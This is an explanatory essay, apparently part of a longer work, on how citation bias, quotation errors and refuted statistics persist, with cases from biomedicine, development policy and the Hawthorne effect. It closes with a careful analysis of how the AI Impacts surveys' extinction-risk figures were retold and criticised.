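Greenberg chose a claim he had reason to doubt, so his network cannot show how common such distortions are. His remark that many biomedical beliefs may be information cascades is a conjecture. He classified the statements himself, and some classifications, such as whether an author had diverted a source's meaning, call for judgment. A second neurologist, Anthony Amato, checked the extracted text and citations for only 17 percent of the papers, though these included every paper with data. Greenberg also did no experiments to test the claim, which could be true even if its literature is badly distorted.

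Equating a paper's authority with belief in its claims is another assumption. A high score shows that authors in the field cited the paper heavily, which is good evidence that they knew of it, but doctors and researchers may have doubts they never published.

In *Distortions in Scientific Literature*, part of a University of Illinois project, Dong, Huang and Zhou (2018) repeated the analysis on the same papers. This can catch mistakes in the calculations or sorting, but it can't show whether other claims have similar networks. That requires analyzing a different claim.

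### How common is citation bias?

Researchers had measured citation bias long before they mapped whole networks. In *Citation bias*, Gøtzsche describes his 1987 study of reports on trials of anti-inflammatory drugs for arthritis. For each report, he compared the earlier trials it cited with all those it could have cited. The selection favoured the new drug in 44 reports, went against it in 22 and was neutral in 10. Favourable selection was clearly more common, but a third of the skewed selections went against the new drug.

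Duyx, Urlings and colleagues (2017), in *Scientific citations favor positive results*, combined 52 studies of citation bias. Articles with statistically significant results received 1.6 times as many citations as those without. Articles whose authors explicitly concluded that their hypothesis was supported received 2.7 times as many as the others, which suggests that authors cite one another's conclusions more than their data. In a field with equal numbers of supportive and unsupportive papers, a ratio of 2.7 would give the supportive ones 73 percent of the citations. The muscle-disease network is an extreme case, since each supportive paper there received more than 20 times as many citations as each critical one.

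Gøtzsche criticises this review for claiming to cover all the available evidence while omitting his 1987 study. He found that one of the reviewers' search terms brings up the study in PubMed, and that three of the papers they included cite it. He has an obvious interest in the matter, but anyone can repeat the search.

Research on citation bias may also overstate the bias. In *Citation Biases and Citation-Boosting Strategies*, Lund, Lie and colleagues reviewed 165 studies of what makes health research attract citations. Of 786 analyses, 55 percent found that the factor under test raised citation rates, 6 percent found that it lowered them, and 32 percent found no effect. The reviewers suspect publication bias, because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published.

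Two studies, each of a single claim, used a stricter method than counting citations. They listed every earlier paper each author could have cited, then estimated how a paper's features changed the odds that the author cited it.

*Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A* (Urlings, Duyx and colleagues, 2019) examined citations in research on a chemical used in food containers. Authors had 12,432 opportunities to cite one of 169 papers and did so 808 times. Papers that concluded the chemical was harmful were about 1.5 times as likely to be cited. Who wrote a paper mattered more. Papers by authors with the most earlier citations in the field were about three times as likely to be cited as papers by those with the fewest, and authors were about five times as likely to cite their own work as anyone else's.

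Duyx, Urlings and colleagues (2017), in *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water*, studied 36 papers on whether indoor pools cause childhood asthma. Authors cited papers that affirmed the link on 42 percent of possible occasions and papers that denied it on 32 percent. This difference did not hold up in every analysis, but authors strongly favored citing their own papers. Citation in this literature was therefore selective, but not clearly biased towards one answer.

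A third case looks more like the muscle-disease network. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reviews the evidence for removing tumours that have spread from the bowel to the lungs. The reviewers examined the citations in 51 follow-up studies and described a "frenzy of mutual citation" among people who already believed in the operation. An article that questioned the operation's effectiveness received only two citations.

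Citation bias does not always favour the more alarming figure or the more popular treatment, so its direction has to be checked in each case. Gøtzsche mentions reviews of pneumococcal vaccines in which unsupportive trials were twice as likely to be cited as supportive ones. The unsupportive trials were also more recent, so the reviewers may have preferred new research. *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon* examines estimates of the damage done by each extra tonne of carbon dioxide, which are closer to a risk figure. It reports weak evidence that authors tend to cite lower estimates than their own, perhaps to make their own look more original. However, authors in five journals tended to cite the higher estimates.

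### How often do citations misstate their sources?

Citation bias concerns which papers an author cites. A quotation error is a citation whose source does not support the statement attached to it, as in the three misreadings that grew into thousands of citation paths. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 quotations against their sources. They estimated that 16.9 percent of quotations contained errors. About half of these errors, or 8.0 percent of quotations, were serious, meaning that the source did not support the claim at all. Minor errors include writing "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Many of the studies also counted it as an error to cite a review for a finding that the review had taken from another paper.

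The rates varied so much between studies that Baethge and Jergas calculated a new study could plausibly find anything from 5 to 46 percent. The 16.9 percent figure is therefore an average over very different fields and methods, not a constant. The rate did not improve over about four decades. Authors in journals with a high impact factor, a measure of how often people cite a journal's articles, did only slightly better than others.

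Older reviews put the quotation error rate at about 20 to 25 percent, higher than the new figure mostly because they used a different denominator, so the drop is little evidence that authors have become more careful. In *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, Mogull (2017) noticed that researchers often divided the number of wrong quotations by the number of references in the list, although authors quote some references several times. If 100 references account for 166 quotations, of which 24 are wrong, dividing by references gives 24 percent and dividing by quotations gives 14.5 percent, which was also Mogull's recalculated rate. About two-thirds of the errors were serious. When Baethge and Jergas applied their new method to the studies in their own earlier review, the rate fell from about 25 percent to 17.0 percent, even though the quotations were the same.

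Baethge and Jergas's estimate may still be too low. Many studies did not report how many quotations were checked, so Baethge and Jergas estimated the number from other studies. The average error rate was 12.7 percent in the studies with estimated counts and 21.5 percent in the rest. They also suspect that theirs may be among the last estimates largely free of the effects of artificial intelligence, which could add errors to papers or help editors find them.

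An error rate of one in six sounds tolerable for a single citation, but chains of citations are less forgiving. Suppose that a claim passes through five citations, with each author relying only on the paper before. If each step has the average error rate and the steps are independent, the chance that every citation is accurate is:

- any error: 0.831^5 ≈ 0.40
- serious errors only: 0.92^5 ≈ 0.66

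On these assumptions, a claim would get through five steps with no errors about 40 percent of the time, and with no serious errors about two-thirds of the time.

Real steps are not independent, which can make a chain more or less reliable than the formula implies. Error rates differ between fields and authors, and this makes long chains more reliable on average. If half of all chains had a 5 percent error rate at each step and the other half had 28.8 percent, the average would still be 16.9 percent, but about 48 percent of the chains would get through five steps without an error, instead of 40. An author can also repair a chain by going back to the original paper.

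Some claims are much easier to misstate than others. Most authors who cited Porter and Jick left out the hospital setting, so that detail usually disappeared at the first step. Authors also copy references from one another without reading the sources. Leng and Leng describe a made-up article that the publisher Elsevier used in a style guide to show how a reference should look. By 2019 it had more than 480 citations, most probably from authors who misunderstood the example. But in 13 linked journal papers, authors cited it as evidence that a plant compound called rutin lowers blood pressure. They may each have copied the reference accurately from the previous paper, in which case comparing each paper only with the one before it would have revealed no error.

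## Why do refuted numbers keep circulating?

Authors who wrote about β amyloid could easily miss the evidence against their claim, because the reviews they relied on left it out. That explanation is weaker for numbers that experts have publicly refuted, yet some of these stay in use for decades afterwards. Development policy has three well-traced examples, all about women in poor countries.

### Women and the world's land

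In 1978 a United Nations publication stated that women received a tenth of the world's income and owned 1 percent of its property. The sociologist Philip Cohen (2012) traced the claim to the publication's editor, Krishna Ahooja-Patel, who had very little global data to work with. According to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, she took some numbers from the available data and derived others from "fragmentary indicators". She assumed the 1 percent figure for property, reasoning that women earned so much less than men that they would normally have nothing left to invest.

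Later versions of the claim about women's share of the world's property replaced property with land and put the share at 1 percent or "less than 2 percent". Oxfam Ireland, an aid charity, circulated the 1 percent version in 2014 and credited the World Bank and the United Nations, but PolitiFact found no hard evidence from either. The World Economic Forum's *Women own less than 20% of the world's land* (2017) gave a much higher limit.

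The main refutation came from the economist Cheryl Doss, who studies land ownership in Africa. She showed how much ownership rates vary by country and by whether joint ownership counts, but she offered no better global figure, because nobody has one. In Senegal, 11 percent of women and 28 percent of men report owning land, while in Rwanda the shares are 54 and 55 percent. The Population Reference Bureau reports from her research that 39 percent of women and 48 percent of men across ten African countries own land alone or jointly. Only 12 percent of women and 31 percent of men own land alone.

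These surveys count owners, not hectares, so they don't directly contradict a claim about how much land women own, but they make it hard to believe for those ten countries. If there are as many women as men, and jointly owned land is excluded, women could own less than 2 percent of the rest only if the average female owner had less than a nineteenth as much land as the average male owner.

### Women and the world's poor

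The claim that women make up 70 percent of the world's poor first appeared in May 1995, in the UN Development Programme's *Human Development Report*. The PolitiFact journalist Jon Greenberg (2014) found the figure in the foreword and overview, but no table in the report divided the very poor by sex. Inge Kaul, who directed the office that produced the report, would not say whether she wrote those lines. She thought the author had probably inferred the figure from gaps between men's and women's earnings. But an earnings gap does not show who is poor, since a wife who earns a third as much as her husband may live in a comfortable household.

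Robert Johnston, a former head of statistical services at the UN, concluded that the figure was "inexplicable except as a mistake". He suspected that someone had taken a number for women and children together and reported it as a number for women alone. The website Economics and Poverty still calls the origin a mystery, although its author asked the report's statistician about the source soon after publication.

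Alain Marcoux, a demographer at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), refuted the figure in 1997 without knowing where it came from, as Singer had done with the theft estimate. With 1.3 billion poor people, the claim implies 910 million women and girls and 390 million men and boys, a difference of 520 million. Poor families have about as many sons as daughters, so nearly all of the difference must be among adults. If 40 percent of the poor were children, for example, there would be 650 million poor women and 130 million poor men. Marcoux wrote that nobody seemed to have ever observed a ratio of nearly five women to one man on any significant scale.

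In 2013, World Bank economists drew on about 600 surveys in 73 countries and found that 50.1 percent of poor people were male. As the World Bank explains, surveys usually measure poverty by household and count everyone in a poor household as poor. They therefore miss women who go without in households that are not poor. The true share of women could be above half, but this doesn't support the claim that 70 percent of the poor are women.

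People went on using the figure throughout.

| Year | Who rejected or contradicted it | Who repeated it |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | | Hillary Clinton, at the UN women's conference in Beijing |
| 1997 | Marcoux | |
| 2000 | The UN Development Fund for Women, which found no data behind it | |
| 2006 | | The same Fund, in a fundraising mailer |
| 2008 | The aid charity CARE, which told its staff not to use it | |
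| 2010 | Duncan Green, head of research at Oxfam GB | |
| 2012 | | Walmart, in a corporate report |
| 2013 | World Bank economists | The Center for American Progress, a think tank |
| 2014 | | US Treasury Secretary Jack Lew; the businesswoman Carly Fiorina; CARE's international website |

In 2008, CARE sent memos warning about the number to 14 member organisations and 10,000 employees. Brian Feagans, its communications director in the United States, told Jon Greenberg that he had to keep repeating the warning because new employees kept finding the number in old reports and assuming it was sound.

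### The girl who reinvests 90 percent

In 2009 Kathryn Moeller, then a doctoral student, was helping to prepare talking points for Bill Clinton. One was that an educated girl who earns an income reinvests 90 percent of it in her family, compared with 35 percent for a boy. The stated source was the Nike Foundation, which she knew did not do that sort of research. *The Ghost Statistic that Haunts Women's Empowerment* (Moeller, 2019) describes her search for the real source.

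She never found the number's source. The State Department cited the World Bank, whose spokesperson told her that there was no source. The World Economic Forum cited the Nike Foundation, whose spokesperson sent her to a book of photographs that credited only a "United Nations study". The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization pointed to a report that the Nike Foundation had funded, and that report cited a Nike Foundation media document, which led her back to the foundation.

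Other copies of the statistic cited different sources. World Pulse's *The Girl Effect* (2011) credited a 2003 article in Yale's student newspaper, and Women Deliver's *Invest in Girls and Women* cited only "UNAC, 2012". The wording also varied. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2012, Sheryl Sandberg of Facebook said that women spend 90 percent of their income on their children, and did not mention education.

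Nobody has shown that 90 percent is false, although an FAO spokesperson told Moeller that it "seems high". The World Bank took the number off its website after her inquiries, and The Story Exchange, a site about women in business, reported that the Gates Foundation and the United Nations told Moeller they had stopped citing it. The claim is still on pages such as The Life You Can Save's *Unleashing Half the World's Potential*, but that page has no date and may be older than her essay. The evidence that this number kept circulating after being refuted is therefore weaker than the evidence for the 70 percent.

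### Papers that cite a debunking as support

Authors sometimes cite a refutation as evidence for the claim it refutes. Andreas Stang found that this had happened to his critique of a quality scale. Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, looked for the same pattern in a longer dispute over the Hawthorne effect. The effect is named after a Western Electric factory where, in the 1920s and 1930s, workers supposedly produced more whether researchers made the lighting brighter or dimmer. The term now usually means that people behave differently when they know someone is watching. Although the effect isn't a number, authors often cite it in passing, as they would a statistic.

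Letrud and Hernes chose three heavily cited papers that criticised the Hawthorne effect. Franke and Kaul (1978) did the first statistical analysis of the factory data and briefly endorsed earlier critics of the effect. Jones (1992) found "slender or no evidence" of it in the data from one test room. Wickström and Bendix (2000) argued that the original studies had never properly shown the effect and that the term was too vague to be useful.

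The two researchers separately read every article they could obtain that cited these papers, then compared their judgements. If they could not agree on an article, they counted it as neutral.

| Critical paper | Citing articles | Rejected the effect | Neutral | Affirmed the effect | Affirmed it and cited the critique as support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franke and Kaul | 277 | 17 | 63 | 197 | 189 |
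| Jones | 140 | 18 | 19 | 103 | 60 |
| Wickström and Bendix | 196 | 5 | 23 | 168 | 155 |
| All | 613 | 40 | 105 | 468 | 404 |

Two-thirds of the citing articles presented a critique as support for the idea it criticised, a practice called citation diversion. Only 6.5 percent rejected the effect.

However, the definition of support was broad. Most of the diverted citations came from authors explaining how they had avoided the Hawthorne effect in their own research. They took the effect for granted and needed a reference for the term, but weren't claiming that Jones had proved it. Choosing heavily cited critiques may also exaggerate the pattern, because a paper can become heavily cited as a handy reference for a term.

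Letrud and Hernes suggest that the critiques may even have increased the number of articles affirming the effect. Their counts can't show this, since many of the same authors might have affirmed it anyway and cited something else. The counts also can't show how many readers the critiques convinced, because a convinced author has no reason to mention the effect. Letrud and Hernes allow that such readers may be the majority. But since they don't write about it, someone new to the subject will find nearly twelve affirming articles for each one that rejects the effect.

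### Retracted papers and corrected beliefs

A retraction, in which a journal formally withdraws a paper, is about the strongest correction in science. Hsiao and Schneider (2021), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction. Of these, 722, or 5.4 percent, acknowledged the retraction. Budd, Sievert and Schultz (1998), in *Phenomena of Retraction*, had found a similar share, 19 out of 299. Some of the citing authors had probably finished writing before the retraction appeared. Researchers who knew of a retraction could often leave the paper out, so 5.4 percent is not the share who knew.

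Experiments can test how people respond to a correction they have definitely seen. In Johnson and Seifert's *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message attributed the fire to paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one stated that the closet had been empty. Most participants remembered the correction, but many still used the paint and gas to explain details of the fire. They did so less often when the messages gave another cause, such as arson.

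Researchers have also tested whether corrections make people believe a false claim more strongly. *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) found this among American conservatives who read that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction, but that result now looks like an exception. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2019) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people, and none of them backfired. *The Global Effectiveness of Fact-Checking* (Porter and Wood, 2021) found that fact-checks reduced false beliefs in experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

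People who read a correction therefore tend to accept it, at least for a while, so stubborn belief is a poor explanation for most zombie statistics. But the participants in these experiments did not have jobs that depended on the claim, and the experiments did not test whether they would repeat it in a speech a year later.

### How long the Justice Department took

In an October 2009 speech for Domestic Violence Awareness Month, US Attorney General Eric Holder called murder by an intimate partner "the leading cause of death for African-American women ages 15 to 45", according to the text on the Department of Justice website. He made the same claim in another speech that year.

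The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, compared the claim with data from the Centers for Disease Control. In 2007 cancer killed the most Black women of those ages (2,192), followed by heart disease, accidents and HIV. Homicide came fifth, with 867 deaths. In the 16 states with suitable data, partners committed about 65 percent of the homicides, which suggests roughly 560 deaths nationwide, about a quarter of the cancer toll. The refutation was circulating by February 2011, when Hot Air published *DoJ perpetuating domestic-violence myths*.

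The department eventually added a note at the end of the speech, which still contains the claim. The note is undated, but it names one of the claim's sources, a 2003 study by the department's research institute. The institute's 2003 article on this research, Campbell, Webster and colleagues' *Assessing Risk Factors for Intimate Partner Homicide*, now describes homicide of any kind as "a leading cause" of death in this group, and a bracketed remark dates that revision to March 11, 2014. The department therefore corrected its source almost four and a half years after the speech and about three years after the refutation was published. By comparison, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change withdrew its mistaken date for the disappearance of Himalayan glaciers in less than three years.

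The note also understates the error. It refers to "recent figures" that put cancer and heart disease ahead, which suggests the claim was true until recently. But the Volokh Conspiracy found the same ranking for the whole period from 1999 to 2007.

### Which explanations have evidence?

Refuted numbers often help a cause. The UN Development Fund for Women went $20 million into the red in 1994, and its rescue plan included marketing to attract donors, which put the 70 percent figure in its mailers. The fundraising writer Tom Ahern told Jon Greenberg that 60 percent might not sound bad enough, and 50 percent would be "just like men". Helping a cause explains well why people adopt a number, but less clearly why they keep it after a refutation. CARE had the same cause and banned the figure, and researchers who mention the Hawthorne effect in a methods section mostly have no cause to serve.

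Checking a number usually takes more work than repeating it, and Moeller's search shows how much more. But some refuted numbers were easy to check, so effort can't be the whole explanation. Anyone at the Justice Department could have looked up the leading causes of death in a public database. The writer at the Volokh Conspiracy guessed that whoever put the line in the speech made an honest mistake and that nobody else checked it. A claim from a government institute or a UN report doesn't seem to need checking.

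The best-supported explanation is that corrections reach fewer people than the original claims. Few authors who cite a retracted paper mention the retraction, and CARE's memos, like the journal's note on the Porter and Jick letter, could miss people who came across the claim elsewhere. Organisations also tend to correct themselves without announcing it. UN statisticians stopped using the 70 percent figure. Lew's press office told Jon Greenberg that Lew would not repeat it, but Greenberg expected no public correction. After the World Bank deleted the 90 percent figure, anyone who had copied it and went back to check would have found the page missing, with no warning about the figure. The Justice Department was slow to act, but it did add a note to Holder's speech that anyone who returns to it can read.

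Some refuted numbers persist partly because there is no better number. No global figure exists to replace the 2 percent for land, and Johnson and Seifert's participants gave up a false explanation more readily when they had another one. But a better number is not always enough. Fact sheets repeated the claim, from American campaigns against domestic violence, that women who kill their batterers get longer sentences than men who kill their partners. A 1994 government report had given average sentences of 17.5 years for husbands who killed their wives and 6.2 years for wives who killed their husbands. In 2007, Gelles still counted the claim among the most common in his field.

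These cases can't show which explanation matters most. Researchers wrote about these numbers because they kept circulating after being refuted, and nobody has counted the refuted numbers that people stopped using. A trait that all the famous examples share, such as an emotive subject, might be just as common among the numbers that fell out of use.

### A rough number for a good cause

Some people would defend the land figure even if they knew its history. Women do own less land than men in every African country where Doss examined plot-level data, and a widow who loses her farm needs help before better surveys are done. A striking number gets attention, and its message is broadly right. Brendan Nyhan, who co-authored the 2010 experiment on Iraq, told Jon Greenberg that the 70 percent claim thrives for a similar reason, because it "expresses some larger truth that you already believe in".

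Doss, who supports the cause, rejects the argument. She replies that advocates lose credibility when they make inaccurate claims and can't measure change without credible data. Duncan Green gave his fellow campaigners the same warning about credibility.

The point about credibility is plausible, but neither of them offers evidence that a campaign lost support this way. The 70 percent figure stayed respectable for two decades, with little visible harm to those who used it. The point about measurement is stronger. If campaigners keep repeating "less than 2 percent", a government gets no credit for giving land titles to a million women and no blame for taking land away from women. The 70 percent claim was the same in 1995 and 2014, whatever had happened to poor women in between.

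The defence also requires the number to be roughly right, which someone has to check. The 90 percent claim has some support, since Moeller accepts research by Duncan Thomas in which mothers' income improved family nutrition four to seven times as much as fathers' income. There is little support for the 70 percent claim, because the best available surveys show no gap. Doss recommends making the general claim in words and then giving a number for a place that has data. For land, that could be: "Women own less land than men. In Senegal, 11 percent of women own land, compared with 28 percent of men."

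## Where did "half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction" come from?

Nobody could find a source for the claim that girls reinvest 90 percent of their income. The best-known survey claim about AI comes from AI Impacts, which published its questions, results and anonymised answers. Readers can use these to check what was said both by people who spread the claim and by people who tried to debunk it, and both groups made mistakes.

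### What AI Impacts asked in 2022

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) drew its sample from everyone who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. The organisers randomly divided these researchers between this survey and another team's, then emailed about 4,271 people whose addresses they could find. Between June and August 2022, 738 people answered at least part of the survey, a response rate of 17 percent.

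One question dated from the 2016 survey. Respondents were asked to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 percent probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity.

| Effect on humanity | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 10% | 24% |
| On balance good | 20% | 26% |
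| More or less neutral | 15% | 18% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 17% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 14% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. 48 percent of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10 percent, and 25 percent gave it zero. A journalist could truthfully report either that nearly half saw a substantial risk or that a quarter saw none.

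Katja Grace, who led the survey, decided that "extremely bad" was too vague and added two questions. One asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of 149 answers was 5 percent. The other asked for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome. The median of 162 answers was 10 percent, so at least 81 people answered 10 percent or more. The claim about half of AI researchers is based on those 81 answers.

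The two medians are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, since someone might also use an obedient system to kill everyone, so extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, called the result weird and suggested that it might be due to chance, because different people answered the two questions. AI Impacts also mentions the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to judge a specific story more likely because it resembles what one expects.

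Chance could easily have produced the gap, because people tend to answer in round numbers. If 51 people answer 5 percent and 49 answer 10 percent, the median is 5 percent. If two people switch from 5 to 10, the median doubles. Grace noted that the middle of the distribution lay close to the divide between 5 and 10 percent, so the two groups may have given very similar answers. Even if the 162 people were a random sample, the share giving at least 10 percent would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

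### Three retellings

AI Impacts was the first to shorten the wording. Grace's announcement described the new questions as being about human extinction and put the words about disempowerment in footnotes, much as Gelles's abstract gave his 55 percent without its sampling method. She still reported both medians, as a range of 5 to 10 percent, but the people who made the claim famous repeated only the 10 percent figure.

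Tristan Harris, a campaigner on the social effects of technology, used the claim as the main argument of a popular talk. His website stated that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance that humans would "go extinct from their inability to control AI". In 2023 Harris, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Aza Raskin used the same survey in a New York Times essay. In TIME, the physicist Max Tegmark cited a survey in which half of AI researchers put the chance of AI "causing human extinction" at 10 percent or more.

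| Version | Who gave the answers | Cause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey question | 162 authors from two conferences | Human inability to control AI | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment |
| Harris's website | "AI researchers" | Human inability to control AI | Extinction |
| New York Times essay | "over 700 top academics" and company researchers | Future AI systems | Extinction or similar disempowerment |
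| Tegmark in TIME | "AI researchers" | AI | Extinction |

The essay stated the full outcome but overstated how many people gave that estimate. More than 700 people answered some part of the survey, so a reader would assume that over 350 gave a chance of 10 percent or more. The essay also described the respondents as leading academics and researchers behind the top AI companies, but AI Impacts required only a paper at one of two conferences.

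Leaving out the loss of control attaches the number to a different question. Tegmark's sentence is about AI causing extinction by any route, and the median answer to the question about that was 5 percent. Of the 149 people who answered it, at most 74 gave more than 5 percent, so Tegmark's "half" was not quite true of them. It may have been close, and 48 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to the vaguer "extremely bad" outcome.

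Leaving out disempowerment matters more, because a respondent might have imagined a future in which everyone survives but humans permanently lose control of their own affairs. Nobody knows how respondents divided their probability between that and literal extinction. Grace later acknowledged that the share for extinction may be low, since some respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments. She also acknowledged that simplifying the results to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

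The essay also compared AI to an aeroplane that half of its engineers say has a 10 percent chance of crashing. Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, objects that nobody has built the plane or knows how to. That objection has weakened as AI systems have improved, but the comparison still misdescribes the respondents, most of whom had not built the systems that people now worry about. It also suggests that the plane is about to take off, while the question set no time limit.

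AI Impacts lists ten notable places that had cited the survey by spring 2023, five of them in the New York Times. Someone who read all five might think that several surveys had reached the same conclusion. This is an example of the woozle effect, though the original survey answers were real.

### Where the "4 percent" came from

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell fact-checked the claim in 2023 and was not convinced that the survey supported it. Mathias Sundin of the site Warp News went further and called it a factoid. His main objection was that only 4 percent of the people invited had answered the question:

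162 ÷ 4,271 ≈ 3.8 percent

The division is correct, but the result is not a response rate, which is the share of people asked a question who answer it. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave most questions to randomly chosen subsets of respondents. Most of the 738 never saw the control question, so they could not have declined to answer it. If AI Impacts had split those 162 people between two wordings of the question, Sundin's method would give each wording a response rate of 2 percent, even though nobody had behaved differently.

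Sundin also divided 162 by 738 and called the result, 22 percent, low. That figure mainly reflects how many people AI Impacts chose to ask. In Best's terms, this is a transformation, because a number that describes the survey's design was treated as a measure of researchers' reluctance to answer. Readers will imagine hundreds of people seeing the question and skipping it, which makes concern about AI look rarer than the evidence warrants.

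AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace published in October 2025, answers this criticism with data from the 2023 survey. AI Impacts showed most questions to between 5 and 50 percent of respondents. On average, 96 percent of the people who saw a question answered it, and no question fell below 90 percent. About 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. The real response rate for an extinction question in 2023 was therefore about 14 percent, slightly below the survey's overall rate of 15 percent.

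The FAQ also includes a pessimistic case in which the 5 percent who dropped out were the least worried people in the sample, and the 5 percent who then skipped the later extinction question were the least worried of those who remained. The true median would then be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which was still 5 percent.

This reply is convincing for 2023 but less complete for 2022. AI Impacts says on its page about the earlier survey that some of the 738 responses were partial, but doesn't give a completion rate. Sundin counted 559 answers to the question with five outcomes. Some people may therefore have dropped out before they reached the extinction questions, though far too few to produce a figure of 4 percent.

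Sundin was right about several other things. He noticed that retellers had picked the question with the higher median, that the essay's 700 was wrong, and that authors at two conferences do not represent all AI researchers. But his summary contains its own mutant statistic, the claim that twice as many respondents believed in a good outcome as in a bad one. His counts show that 110 people gave at least a 50 percent chance to an extremely good outcome, and 50 did so for an extremely bad one. At least 399 of the 559 respondents gave neither outcome that high a chance, so the comparison leaves out most of them.

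### The people who did not reply

Random assignment makes the 162 a fair sample of the people who took the survey, but it doesn't correct for the 83 percent who didn't respond. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the survey overstated how many researchers are worried.

A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Let s be the share of respondents who gave at least 10 percent, and suppose that researchers who hold that view are k times as likely to reply as the others. The share among everyone invited is then:

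s ÷ (s + k × (1 − s))

| How likely worried researchers are to reply, compared with others | True share if half of respondents gave at least 10% |
|---|---|
| 0.8 times | 56% |
| Equally likely | 50% |
| 1.2 times | 45% |
| 1.5 times | 40% |
| Twice | 33% |

Even in the last row, a third of researchers would give at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe. Because of non-response, the true share could be much smaller than half, but the bias would have to be extreme for the concern to be rare.

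AI Impacts took several steps to limit the problem. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received $50. About 15 percent of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but many of them had probably gone before extinction first came up, on the third page. In 2022, Grace also sent invitations under different logos and affiliations, including those of institutes known for work on AI risk, and saw no sensible pattern in who replied. She describes this as a way to raise the response rate, not a careful experiment.

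Grace acknowledges that some AI safety researchers were eager to take part. She estimates their share from a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, to which only 10.3 percent answered "a great deal". If everyone in that group put the risk at 10 percent or more, removing them from the sample would lower a share of 50 percent to about 44 percent.

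Her strongest evidence comes from people who had thought about the subject little or very little. Their median answer was also 5 percent, and they are unlikely to have taken the survey because they feared AI. This is good evidence that enthusiasts did not create the 5 percent median, but weaker evidence for the claim about half of researchers. When people answer in round numbers, two sets of answers can differ greatly and still have the same median. Between 2016 and 2022, for example, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome rose from 9 to 14 percent while the median stayed at 5. The group that had thought less about AI could likewise have had the same median but a much smaller share of people at 10 percent or above.

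Other differences between those who replied and those who didn't bias the results in both directions. In 2023 women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate, and they expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Women made up only about a tenth of the people invited, so their lower response rate can't have changed the results much. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia replied at 84 percent of the average rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, which suggests that the survey slightly understated concern.

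Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher and not the author of the fact-check, told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that she ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that the survey therefore attracted more junior people and others keen to be heard. She also objected that AI Impacts had left out the leading venues for research on AI and ethics. Higher payments and more reminders would not fix that omission, because the researchers it excluded were never invited.

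In 2024 Grace gave people who declined the survey a link where they could explain why. Only 12 out of tens of thousands did, which is far too few to estimate anything. Two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research. As a better test, she suggests paying some people much more than $50 and seeing whether the extra respondents answer differently. If their answers matched, the remaining non-response would matter much less.

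A 15 percent response rate is not unusual. The FAQ cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26 percent and the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10 percent. This shows that AI Impacts did a competent job, but a sample with a typical response rate can still be biased.

### The larger survey of 2023

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023 with nearly the same questions. It wrote to about 20,000 authors from six publication venues instead of two, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 respondents. It also added a version of the extinction question limited to the next 100 years.

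| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, "e.g. human extinction" | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | not asked | 5% | 5% |
| Failure to control AI causes it | not asked | 10% | 10% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 5% |

These are all medians. The question about control again had the higher median, this time in a larger sample, so chance is a less likely explanation than it seemed in 2022. This suggests that mentioning a loss of control raises people's answers. If so, neither 5 nor 10 percent is the researchers' view independent of the wording. Anyone who quotes only one number is also choosing which question to report.

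The 2023 survey is a much better test of the claim about half of researchers, because thousands of people answered some version of the extinction question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reported that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. "Half" is therefore at the top of the range. A fair short version would give the full range and specify that the respondents were AI authors surveyed in 2023.

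On the general question, which 1,321 people answered, the mean was again much higher than the median, at 16.2 percent against 5. Someone could quote the mean to frighten people or the median to calm them without misquoting the survey. The median better describes a typical respondent, while the mean gives weight to the minority who were very worried.

### How the press reported it

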